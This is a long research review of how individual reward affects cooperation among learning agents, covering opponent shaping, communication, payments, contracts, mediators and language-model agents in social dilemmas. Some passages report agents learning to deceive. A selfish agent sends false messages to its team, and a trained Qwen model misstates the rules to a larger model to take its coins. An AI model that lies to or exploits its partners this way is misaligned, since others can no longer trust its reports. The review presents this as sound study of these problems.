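Learning-aware training still depends on dividing agents into naive learners that update often and learning-aware agents that update rarely. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) removed this division in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They trained agents on the prisoner's dilemma with individual reward and no term for the partner's learning, and changed only the opponents.

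Each agent was a recurrent network that could remember earlier rounds of a 100-round episode. It played half of its episodes against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy made of five random probabilities, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of opponent it had, so it had to work this out from the opponent's moves.

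Weis and colleagues used two learning algorithms. The first, A2C, is a standard policy-gradient method that treats the opponent as part of the environment, so the agents are independent learners. The second, predictive policy improvement, trains a network to predict the next action, observation and reward. It then uses the network to simulate 15 rounds ahead for each possible action and makes actions with higher simulated reward more likely.

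| Opponents in training | Does the agent know who it is playing? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learners and fixed strategies | No | Cooperation |
| Learners and fixed strategies | Yes | Defection |
| Learners only | – | Defection |

Both algorithms gave these results over ten random seeds. In the second condition, the agent received the five probabilities of a fixed opponent at the start of the episode, or a marker if the opponent was another learner.

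The fixed strategies give agents a reason to identify their opponents. Suppose a fixed opponent considers only the agent's last move, and cooperates with probability x if the agent cooperated and y if it defected. With payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, cooperating lowers the agent's immediate reward by 1 and raises its expected reward in the next round by 2(x − y). This is worthwhile only if x exceeds y by more than 0.5, which is true of one such opponent in eight if x and y are random. An agent that cannot tell opponents apart does best to defect against all of them. An agent that immediately recognises the opponents worth cooperating with earns about 4 points more per episode on average. The trained agents did learn to adapt, although this gain is small compared with the roughly 100 points that constant defection earns.

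Weis and colleagues then tested each stage of the process separately, using predictive policy improvement:

1. They trained an agent against fixed strategies only. It learned to identify its opponent and switch to the best reply within an episode.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The frozen agent still adapted to its opponent during each episode, much as a naive learner adapts between episodes, and the new agent learned to extort it.
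3. They trained two of these extorters against each other. Each drew the other into cooperating more during an episode, and training then reinforced the change.

An agent in the mixed group therefore has both roles that Meulemans and colleagues describe. Its memory makes it a naive learner within an episode, and it learns through weight updates to shape other agents that adapt in the same way.

The third stage was less reliable with A2C. In five runs, pairs of extorters first moved towards cooperation, but some later returned to defection.

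Agents that knew who their opponents were probably defected because the marker lets a network learn one policy for fixed strategies and another for learners. What the network learns about adapting to fixed strategies then need not carry over to games between learners, which end in defection, as they do when learners play only each other.

These results suggest that individual reward does not by itself prevent cooperation or agent modelling. All three conditions used the same game and the same individual reward, but only two ended in defection. The agents trained against fixed strategies also learned to identify their opponents and act on what they had learned, although their only reward was their own payoff. The outcome depended on whether opponents varied and whether the agent had to infer who they were. Partner variety had a similar effect on memory in the soup experiments of Mon-Williams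 and colleagues, where agents had a shared reward.

The experiment also separates the two claims against individual reward. Agents given their opponent's exact probabilities knew more about it than they could have inferred from play, but cooperated less with other learners. So more information about an opponent can lower the group return.

These results support only limited generalisation. The evidence for modelling is behavioural, since Weis and colleagues did not probe the agents' memories. They tested only a two-player game with two actions. Its episodes always lasted 100 rounds, so fully rational players who knew this would defect throughout, and cooperation depends on small networks behaving as if the game had no end. For predictive policy improvement, the learners-only condition removed the fixed strategies from the network's pretraining data as well as from the opponents, so the comparison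 does not isolate the effect of the opponents, whereas with A2C only the opponents changed.

The result also depends on the mix of training opponents. Cooperation appeared when half the episodes were against fixed strategies and disappeared when none were, and the experiment does not show what share is enough. Real groups of agents may not contain a suitable mix, and if their owners train them separately, nobody can arrange one.

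### Using one's own rewards to judge others' outcomes

Two methods from October 2026 let agents take other agents' interests into account without seeing those agents' rewards. They show that agents can cooperate without sharing their rewards, but not that purely selfish learners will cooperate, because neither method maximises only the agent's own payoff.

One is the method of Mohamed and colleagues, in which each agent learns a model of its own reward and uses it to estimate what others receive. Adding these estimates to the agent's reward gives a mixed reward with estimated values in it. The alternative, self-referenced advantage, leaves the reward alone and changes how the agent updates its policy. Agent i evaluates each of agent j's steps by calculating

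δᵢⱼ = r̂ᵢⱼ + γVᵢ(o′ⱼ) − Vᵢ(oⱼ),

where r̂ᵢⱼ is the reward that agent i thinks it would have received in j's place, oⱼ and o′ⱼ are what j observes before and after the step, and Vᵢ is agent i's own estimate of future return. The result is positive if the step went better for j than agent i would have expected in that position. Agent i combines these values over time into a score for j, and its social preference determines how much weight this score gets. A simply benevolent agent adds the others' average score, multiplied by a fixed weight, to its own advantage. This resembles Advantage Alignment, but the weight does not depend on how the others have behaved, so a benevolent agent does not retaliate. An inequity-averse agent gives j's score a positive weight when it is ahead of j and a negative weight when it is behind, so its updates can favour actions that hold back agents who are ahead.

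Inequity aversion worked better as part of the reward, while simple benevolence worked better as part of the policy update. When agents could see only part of the map, the policy-update version still supported cooperation, whereas inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards had stopped cooperating.

Mohamed and colleagues also used the game Escape Room, in which some agents must take a penalty to pull a lever before others can leave. Agents with estimated rewards did as well as those that saw the true ones, but the same agents took the penalty every time. To spread the penalty, the researchers gave each agent a record of everyone's estimated returns from earlier episodes, which reduced the value of further gains to agents that were already ahead. The agents then shared the job of pulling the lever.

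The other method is reciprocal Q-augmentation, from Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*. It uses an explicit model that predicts how the partner will respond to each action the agent might take. The agent then swaps places with its partner, using its own Q-function to estimate how good the result would be for the partner:

Q_C(s, aᵢ, aⱼ) = Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, aⱼ) + α · Qᵢ(s, âⱼ, aᵢ).

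Here âⱼ is the predicted response to aᵢ. The second term uses âⱼ in place of the agent's own action and aᵢ in place of the partner's.

In a single round with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose the model predicts that the partner will cooperate whatever the agent does. Cooperating is then worth 3 + 3α to the agent, and defecting is worth 5, because the partner then gets 0. The agent prefers to cooperate if α is above 2/3, which matches the 3:2 ratio of own to other's reward at which this dilemma disappears. Here, however, the agent never needs to see its partner's payoff.

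The agent learns a second policy with a minus sign in place of the plus, which rewards it for making the partner worse off. It keeps a running measure of how cooperative the partner has been and uses this to switch between the two policies, much like Tit-for-Tat.

Morri and colleagues tested the method in three repeated matrix games and the two-player version of Clean Up. When both agents used the cooperative policy, they learned to cooperate faster and more fully than agents with a shared reward. This may be because each still learned its Q-function from its own reward, which is less noisy than the two agents' total. A single agent that switched between policies could also teach cooperation to an ordinary learner that would otherwise have defected. This worked whether the teacher was frozen or still learning.

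Swapping places works only if the partner's situation is similar to the agent's own. Their payoffs can differ in size, but both agents must have the same actions and rank the outcomes in the same order. An agent that likes apples would misjudge a partner that does not. Morri and colleagues also assume that both agents see the full state of the game, and they limit the method to two players. With two players, an agent always knows who defected and can punish that partner alone. In an orchard with seven agents, leaving the river dirty to punish one would also punish the other five.

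## Experiments with communication, payments and agreements

Opponent shaping changes how agents learn. Designers can also give agents more options, such as sending messages, paying one another or signing agreements, and let them learn when to use these.

### Why a channel alone may not help

Suppose agent A can see which of two trees has six ripe apples, and agent B cannot. A has time to pick four alone. If B joins in, they pick three each. Under shared reward, A should tell B where the apples are, because the pair then collects six instead of four. Under individual reward, A earns more by sending B to the other tree. But if A always did this, B would learn to do the opposite of what A recommends. A therefore does best if its messages are unrelated to where the apples are, and B learns to ignore them.

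In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate has a further weakness. Even a partner that believed the promise would earn more by defecting.

Economists call such messages cheap talk. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) defines cheap talk as messages that cost nothing, do not bind the sender and cannot be verified by the receiver. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk conveys less information as the interests of sender and receiver diverge.

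### Negotiating with and without binding offers

In the main experiment of *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each has its own secret value for each kind of item. They take turns proposing a division until one accepts the other's latest proposal, and both get nothing if they run out of turns. In some versions they see each other's proposals, which bind the proposer. They may also be able to send non-binding messages made of arbitrary symbols.

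The table gives the pair's total payoff as a fraction of the best possible total.

| Reward | No channel | Symbols only | Symbols and visible proposals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Shared | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Exchanging symbols alone did not help agents with individual reward. Most of their messages repeated a single symbol, and one agent or the other took everything. Classifiers trained to predict the agents' secret values from the messages were right 21% and 25% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Under shared reward, a classifier could predict the second agent's values with 81% accuracy. That agent had learned to report its values, and the first agent used them to work out the best division.

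The two pairs differed only in their reward, which explains why one learned to use the symbols and the other did not. But the channel's benefit was small, because agents with shared reward already scored 0.95 without it. The agents also had no memory of earlier games, so they could not distrust a partner for having lied in one. The researchers suspect that repeated play would make messages more reliable.

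Agents with individual reward could still learn about their partners. In a community of ten, a selfish agent playing against the one prosocial member scored 0.81 when it saw only proposals and 0.96 when it could also see who it was facing. The agents' learned representations of the others' name tags formed separate groups for selfish and prosocial members, although nobody had told the agents which members were selfish or prosocial.

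Agents trained on individual reward can learn to communicate despite some conflict of interest. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) uses a game in which a sender knows its target on a circle and sends a message to a receiver, which then chooses a point. The receiver's own target lies a fixed angle away from the sender's. At 60°, honesty still benefits both agents, because a fully informed receiver lands 60° from the sender's target, while a random guess would be 90° off on average. At 180°, one agent's gain is always the other's loss. The agents communicated less as the angle grew, and communication failed at about 120°. The researchers also could not reproduce the earlier result for the symbol channel in the negotiation game.

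### A selfish agent in a cooperative team

Receivers can protect themselves from misleading messages only if they can learn to ignore them. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) tested receivers that could not learn to do this. They trained teams to maximise their total return while exchanging messages with nearby teammates. They then replaced one member with an agent that maximised only its own return, and kept the others' policies fixed.

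In two of the tasks, six agents explore a map and earn reward for entering cells that no agent has visited. In the split version, they earn reward only for cells on one side. In the third task, 16 agents have to reach their own goals without blocking one another. The table gives the average return per agent.

| Task | Agents | Whole team cooperative | Selfish agent silent | Selfish agent sends messages | After the team retrains |
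| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploration | Team | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| | Selfish agent | – | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Split exploration | Team | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| | Selfish agent | – | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Path planning | Team | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |
| | Selfish agent | – | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

Sending messages more than doubled the selfish agent's return in every task. Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a network to reconstruct an agent's observations from its messages. The cooperative agents' messages matched what they had seen, but the selfish agent's did not, although nothing in its reward referred to lying. When the agents did not compete for the same cells, the selfish agent's messages made no difference to anyone's return.

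The effect of lying on the group return depended on the task. In the first exploration task, the six agents earned about 332 in total when the selfish agent sent messages and 339 when it was silent, so the lies mostly moved reward from the team to the liar. In path planning, the lies reduced the total from 438 to 171.

Once the team could train again, it learned to counter the messages, and its members recovered most of their losses. Blumenkamp and Prorok describe the adversarial communication as neutralised, but in the first exploration task the total was only about 337, compared with 403 for the fully cooperative team, because the selfish agent now earned very little. They left the case where both sides learn at once to future work. The selfish agent also had an unusual advantage, because it trained with gradients that passed through its teammates' networks and so showed how each message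 would change their actions.

### Learning when to communicate

Individual reward can also improve communication. In CommNet, an earlier system, every agent broadcasts its internal state at each step, receives the average of the others' states, and learns from a shared reward. *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, 2018) introduced IC3Net, which gives each agent an individual reward and a gate it uses to decide whether to broadcast.

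Singh and colleagues tested IC3Net and CommNet at a simulated traffic junction, where cars that know only their own location must avoid collisions. They kept the gate open in this task, so the two systems differed only in the reward. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes.

| Communication | Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Individual | 29.8 | 3.4 | 35.0 |
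| None | Shared | 30.2 | 3.4 | 47.0 |
| Always on | Individual (IC3Net) | 93.0 | 89.3 | 72.4 |
| Always on | Shared (CommNet) | 93.0 | 54.3 | 50.2 |

When the cars could communicate, individual reward did much better than shared reward on the two harder versions, which Singh and colleagues attribute to credit assignment. Without communication, shared reward did better on the hard version. The task also suits individual reward because a car that causes a collision is always in it, so the cars have little conflict of interest.

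Singh and colleagues studied the gate in a game where predators search for a stationary prey. In a cooperative version, a predator at the prey earned more when others joined it, and the predators communicated almost all the time. In a competitive version, a predator there earned less when others joined it, and the predators communicated while searching but stopped once they reached the prey. The prey, which earned reward until a predator found it, learned to stay silent.

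IC3Net is weaker evidence about selfish communication than this suggests. All the agents used the same network weights, and training passed gradients from the receiver's reward back through the messages. Training could therefore improve a message's content for the receiver's benefit, even though the gate depended on the sender's own reward. *Emergent Communication under Competition* also criticises IC3Net's claims about competitive settings. *When to Communicate* (2026) reports that the learned gate makes communication unstable during training.

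### Rewarding influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents an additional reward for influencing one another. For a message m from agent k, the influence on agent j is

D( p(aⱼ | m, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ),

where p(aⱼ | m, sⱼ) gives the probabilities of j's next actions after the message, and p(aⱼ | sⱼ) gives their average over the messages that k might have sent. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

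Suppose B goes left with probability 0.8 after one message and 0.2 after another, and A sends each half the time. On average B goes left half the time, so each message has an influence of 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. If B ignored A's messages, their influence would be zero.

The influence reward trained only the choice of messages. Agents used their own environmental reward to learn how to move, so a receiver could learn to ignore messages that did not help it. In Cleanup and Harvest, groups trained this way earned more for most of training than groups with the same channel but no influence reward. In Cleanup, the best setting gave the message policy no environmental reward.

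Jaques and colleagues argue that messages must be useful to receivers in order to influence them. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, agents that were more responsive to messages also earned more, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This fits the argument, but the correlations might arise because more skilled agents are better at using messages. The argument also depends on repeated contact, which gives receivers time to learn whom to ignore. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail in one-off encounters.

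To calculate its influence on another agent, an agent must know how the other would have responded had it acted differently. In the first experiments, agents could look this up in one another's policies. In a later version without messages, each agent estimated the influence of its own actions using a network that predicted the others' next actions. The agents did not need to see one another's rewards, yet they earned more as a group than the inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues. Learning to predict the others helped somewhat even without the influence reward, but adding the reward helped more.

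### Whether receivers use the messages

Messages can look meaningful without affecting other agents. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) found agents whose messages revealed their own next actions but did not change what the other agents did. This could happen if the same part of a network produces both the action and the message, since the two would then be related even if the other agents ignored the message.

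Researchers distinguish positive signalling, in which messages depend on what the sender sees or does, from positive listening, in which messages change the receiver's behaviour. Bachrach, Eccles and colleagues, in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, added training incentives for both, and their agents performed better. Researchers can test for listening by replacing a message and seeing whether the receiver acts differently.

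Even this test does not show whether the receiver benefits. The frozen teammates in Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiment would have passed it even though they were being misled. *Emergent Communication under Competition* therefore distinguishes communication from manipulation, a distinction that requires measuring both agents' returns.

### Learned payments

Payments let an agent offer others reward rather than only a message. In the fixed reward exchanges described earlier, the designer decides how much each agent gives away, whereas in LIO (Learning to Incentivize Others) each agent learns how much to pay the others and when. Much as in LOLA, the agent estimates how its choice would change the recipient's next policy update, and it looks for payments that raise its own return. The payment is deducted from the giver's reward.

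*Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis by Chelărescu (2021), examined whether both sides gain when one agent pays another. One test used a version of Escape Room in which one agent must pull a lever, losing 1, so that the other can earn 1.1 at the door. Two ordinary learners stayed where they were and earned 0. With LIO, one agent learned to pull the lever and kept pulling it at a loss after the other stopped paying.

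Chelărescu then let agents reject payments. This prevented the exploitation but also ended the cooperation, and both agents went back to earning 0. A payment of p leaves the agent at the lever with p − 1 and the agent at the door with 1.1 − p, so both gain only if p is between 1 and 1.1. This made the test particularly hard, because in the original game, where the door gives a reward of 10, any payment between 1 and 10 would work. The sender also did not get a rejected payment back, so it lost reward if it offered too little.

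Payments can leave the paying agent worse off. In Chelărescu's two-player Cleanup experiment, two ordinary learners earned about 5 each. When LIO agents played, one cleaned the river and ended with about 100, while the other picked apples and paid so much that it ended with −60. The group return therefore rose from 10 to 40. When the apple picker tried to pay less, its partner stopped cleaning.

### Contracts

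A contract fixes the payments before the agents act. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose both players agree that anyone who defects pays the other a fine F. If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 5 − F and cooperating earns 3, so cooperating is better if F is above 2. If the partner defects, defecting earns 1 (the two fines cancel out) and cooperating earns F, so cooperating is better if F is above 1. Any fine above 2 therefore makes cooperation dominant. The table shows the payoffs with a fine of 3.

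| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Defect | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

The players still maximise their individual payoffs, and the total payoff in each cell is the same as before. When both cooperate, neither pays the other. Each player has a reason to sign, since it can expect a payoff of 3 with the contract and only 1 without it.

In a game like Clean Up, a contract would have to refer to something measurable, such as the number of river tiles an agent has cleaned.

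### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that announces a plan in advance and chooses actions for any player who delegates to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the plan could be to cooperate if both players delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone.

If the partner delegates, a player earns 3 by delegating too, but at most 1 by acting for itself, because it then faces a defector. If the partner does not delegate, delegating has the same result as defecting, which is the player's best option. Delegating is therefore never worse than acting alone, and no payments are necessary.

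The tools in this section differ in what they require to be observable and enforceable. The last two rows of the table cover repeated play with one partner and play with changing partners whose records are public.

| Tool | What someone must observe | What someone must enforce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unbinding messages | Whether earlier messages proved useful | Nothing |
| Influence reward | The other agents' actions | An extra reward in each sender's training |
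| Learned payments | The behaviour to pay for | The transfer, but no promise of later payments |
| Contract | Whether anyone has broken the terms | The fine |
| Mediator | Who has delegated | The delegation and the announced plan |
| Repetition | The partner's past moves | Nothing, if the game is likely to continue |
| Reputation | An accurate record of each player's past moves | Nothing, if players expect to play again |

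### Comparing mechanisms with language models

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four of these tools using language models, which can follow a new mechanism's rules without retraining. They told six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4o, to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas. For contracts and mediators, each model proposed a design, and the models then voted and played under the winning design.

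In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The second column is the average over all pairings. For the third column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earn more become more common.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.23 | – |
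| Reputation, partners only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism to support cooperation, the newer models almost always defected, and selection for individual payoff then removed most of the remaining cooperation. With repetition, mediators or contracts, the same selection made cooperation nearly universal. The models were told to maximise their own points in both cases, so the effect of that instruction on the group depended on the rules of the game.

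Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller form of reputation. Universal defection is still an equilibrium too, so the scores partly reflect whether the models reached the cooperative one. The ranking is uncertain where scores are close, because each combination of models ran only three times and results varied between games.

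Contracts benefited some models more than others. One version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated without payments, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues observe that Claude was sometimes "overly nice". Two weaker models, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model, often failed to delegate to mediators even when it was in their interest, which helps explain why contracts did better before selection.

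Reputation worked poorly even though it gave the models more information about their partners. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. Also telling them whom those partners had played seems to have made the results slightly worse. By contrast, a contract with a large enough fine makes cooperation the best choice whatever the partner is like, so a player does not need to predict its partner.

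The benchmark's software collected every payment and carried out every mediator's plan. Agents with different owners would need an institution that both sides trust to do this, and it would need to see what the agents had done.

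## Experiments with language-model agents

Most of the agents described so far started training with random weights, so they had no cooperative habits to lose. Language models have learned from human writing, and many cooperate in simple games before anyone trains them to play. In CoopEval, newer models almost always defected when told to maximise their own points under rules that did not support cooperation. That result shows how models respond to an instruction in a prompt, but researchers have to train a model on individual reward to find out whether the reward removes its cooperative habits.

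### Training on three social dilemmas

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each model played ten-round games against its own latest version, and each player learned only from its own payoffs. The learning algorithm, a multi-agent version of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), runs several games from the same starting conditions. It then makes the choices in a game more likely if they led to a higher return than the average of the other games, and less likely otherwise.

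One of the three games was the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Piche and colleagues renamed the actions A and B so that the models could not simply recall what people have written about the game. In Split No-Comm, two agents divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each agent, and both agents see all the values. Trust-and-Split, a new game, adds conversation and private information. Each round has four steps:

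1. Each agent receives a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands always differ. The agent with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10, and the other values each at 1.
2. The agents take turns to send one message, which may be true or false.
3. Both claim a number of coins at the same time. If the claims add up to more than ten, the agents receive coins in proportion to their claims.
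4. Both see each other's hands and claims before the next round.

If both agents claim all ten coins, they get five each, which are worth 50 to the agent with the winning hand and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. If the agent with the losing hand claims nothing, its partner gets 100, an average of 50. Each agent has the winning hand about half the time, so both earn more over many rounds if they give way when they have the losing hand. In any single round, though, the agent with the losing hand gains 5 by claiming everything, while its partner loses 50. By the calculation in the theory section, exchanging a tenth of their rewards would be enough to remove this incentive.

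With individual reward, every model ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, their rewards started above the level of mutual defection and gradually fell to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models improved briefly before collapsing to greedy play, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low rewards and became greedy without improving first. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other their hands honestly, so they knew which of them valued the coins more, but each still claimed every coin.

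### Shared reward and its weakness

For comparison, Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Trust-and-Split with a shared reward, the sum of both agents' payoffs. They also trained it with Advantage Alignment, the learning rule that weights a partner's interests by how well the interaction has gone so far. The table gives average rewards per round over eight training runs.

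| First agent's training | Second agent's training | First agent | Second agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual reward | Individual reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Shared reward | Shared reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Shared reward | Individual reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Individual reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Shared reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

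Agents with individual reward earned exactly as much as two agents that always claim everything, while agents with shared reward earned almost the maximum. The model, game and basic algorithm were the same, so the type of reward caused the difference.

Agents trained on shared reward did badly with greedy partners, as small networks had in the negotiation game of Duque and colleagues. An agent that claims everything with a winning hand and nothing with a losing one would average 25 against a greedy partner. The shared-reward agents earned only 17.5, so they must also have claimed too little in rounds when they valued the coins more. The mixed pair still earned 68.1 in total, compared with 55 for two greedy agents. Training one agent on shared reward therefore raised the group return but left its owner worse off, so separate owners would have little reason to choose it.

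Advantage Alignment prevented most of this exploitation, but it was less reliable. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, which implies that the other six averaged about 46 when playing against themselves. In the failed runs, the model's language also drifted, and it often stopped following the required answer format. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down into malformed output.

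The Advantage Alignment agents played half of their training games against saved earlier versions of themselves. To test whether varied opponents were enough to produce cooperation, Piche and colleagues kept the saved versions but removed the Advantage Alignment term. Every run ended in greedy play, with a reward of 1.0 in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 2.96 for the full method. By contrast, the small networks of Weis and colleagues, trained on individual reward, learned to cooperate when half of their opponents were random fixed strategies. Saved versions of one agent may be too similar to have this effect, especially if successive versions become greedier.

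### Training against a fixed partner

Piche and colleagues also trained a Qwen agent on individual reward against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI. After about 50 training steps in Trust-and-Split, the Qwen agent began to earn more at the larger model's expense, sometimes by misstating the rules. When it had scissors and its partner had rock, for example, it told GPT-OSS-120B that scissors beat rock and that GPT-OSS-120B should claim fewer coins, and the larger model accepted this. GPT-5 nano, another OpenAI model, lost out in a similar way in a single run. Both partners used low reasoning effort and could not learn between games, so they might have defended themselves better under other conditions.

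A new learner with the same individual reward learned to cooperate when the frozen partner was an Advantage Alignment agent. If the learner claimed everything, the partner responded by doing the same in later rounds, so cooperating gave the learner more reward, as it had for the Q-learners that Sandholm and Crites trained against Tit-for-Tat.

Shared reward has also worked for larger teams of language models. Zarov and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter model to fill every position in teams of up to nine agents. They gave no agent separate credit for its contribution, an approach that had produced lazy agents in some smaller systems. A team of nine scored 39.0% on a set of difficult mathematical proofs, compared with 23.8% for the same model working alone. The study did not include a version trained with individual reward for comparison. In separate tests of collective action, cooperation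 did not improve uniformly and depended on incentives and enforcement, so learning to work for a team's reward may not make a model more cooperative in other situations.

### Reasoning models in a public goods game

Many more studies put language models into games without training them. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Before each round, each agent chooses between a group whose members can reward and punish one another and a group without this option. It then receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into its group's pool, which is multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the members. If all seven agents are in one group, a contributed token returns only 0.23 to the agent that gave it, so each agent does best to contribute nothing, although all of them earn more if everyone contributes.

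The table gives the average contribution and the percentage of contributions that were 5 tokens or fewer, which the study counts as free-riding.

| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7 |
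| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69 |

The bottom five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less on average than the other models, and o1-mini often wrote in its reasoning that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. However, o3-mini at medium reasoning effort never free-rode and always joined the group with rewards and punishments. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from one run each, and the others from five runs each.

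Higher contributions did not always mean higher earnings. GPT-4o mini contributed much more than o3-mini at low effort but earned less, 41.4 tokens per round compared with 43.7. This may be partly because GPT-4o mini made more use of punishment, which costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3.

### Longer memory and less cooperation

Whether a model cooperates can also depend on what its prompt contains. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models in four social dilemmas, with up to 500 rounds per game and a 99% chance of continuing after each round. They varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80. The agents in each game were copies of the same model and were prompted to aim for long-term cumulative reward.

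With no history of earlier rounds, most models cooperated very little in the public goods and trust games. Showing them the last two rounds usually raised cooperation a great deal. As the history grew beyond two rounds, cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game and stayed at 95% or more in the other 10. The table gives examples of cooperation rates.

| Model | Game | 2 rounds visible | 80 rounds visible |
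| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Prisoner's dilemma | 92% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Public goods | 75% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Trust game | 51% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | Trust game | 38% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Prisoner's dilemma | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Public goods | 100% | 100% |

Liu and colleagues describe the decline as severe in all 18 cases, but Mistral dropped only three points in the trust game. The decline was large in many of the other cases.

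An agent needs to remember only one round to play Tit-for-Tat, and the chance of another round was the same throughout, so the payoffs do not explain the decline in cooperation. To test whether long prompts were the problem, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds visible in the trust game but replaced 78 of them with invented records of cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models, so the record of past defections mattered more than the length of the prompt. Letting the models answer without written reasoning also generally reduced the decline. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round without reasoning and in 7% of rounds with it.

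Liu and colleagues then trained Mistral 7B to imitate reasoning about the long-term future, using text from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation in that game rose from 50% to almost 100%, and it also rose in the three games not included in the training text. Nearly all the text ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead. In either case, its behaviour changed while the payoffs and its instructions stayed the same.

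### Why these studies cannot isolate individual reward

In the public goods study and the main memory experiments, no model learned from the payoffs it received, which were only numbers in a prompt. Testing the effect of individual reward would mean training copies of the same model on different rewards, as Piche and colleagues did with Trust-and-Split.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared models that differ in size, training data and developer as well as in reasoning. Reasoning training usually rewards correct answers to problems such as mathematics questions, rather than an agent's own payoff in a game with others. It may encourage a model to look for the move that maximises its payoff, but the study cannot separate this effect from the effects of the other differences between models. The study's prompts also stated no goal, so the models had to infer one.

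The memory experiments are better controlled because they compared each model with itself, but they varied the history. All the agents had the same instruction to pursue long-term reward, yet their cooperation rates still ranged from almost zero to 100%.

### Newer models

More recent models often cooperate even when it is pointless. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five production models in a game where six agents start with 40 units each and have ten rounds to put 120 units, an equal share being 20 each, into a shared pool. If they fall short, they lose all their remaining units with a known probability. The group does best on average by contributing nothing if the chance of loss is below 50%, and by reaching the target exactly if it is above 50%.

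Four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every risk above zero. Four also contributed when the risk was zero, which wasted the units. Huynh and colleagues then told each agent that only its own final payoff mattered, leaving the rest of the neutrally worded prompt unchanged.

| Model | No risk, no stated goal | No risk, own payoff stated | 90% risk, own payoff stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
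| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.0 |
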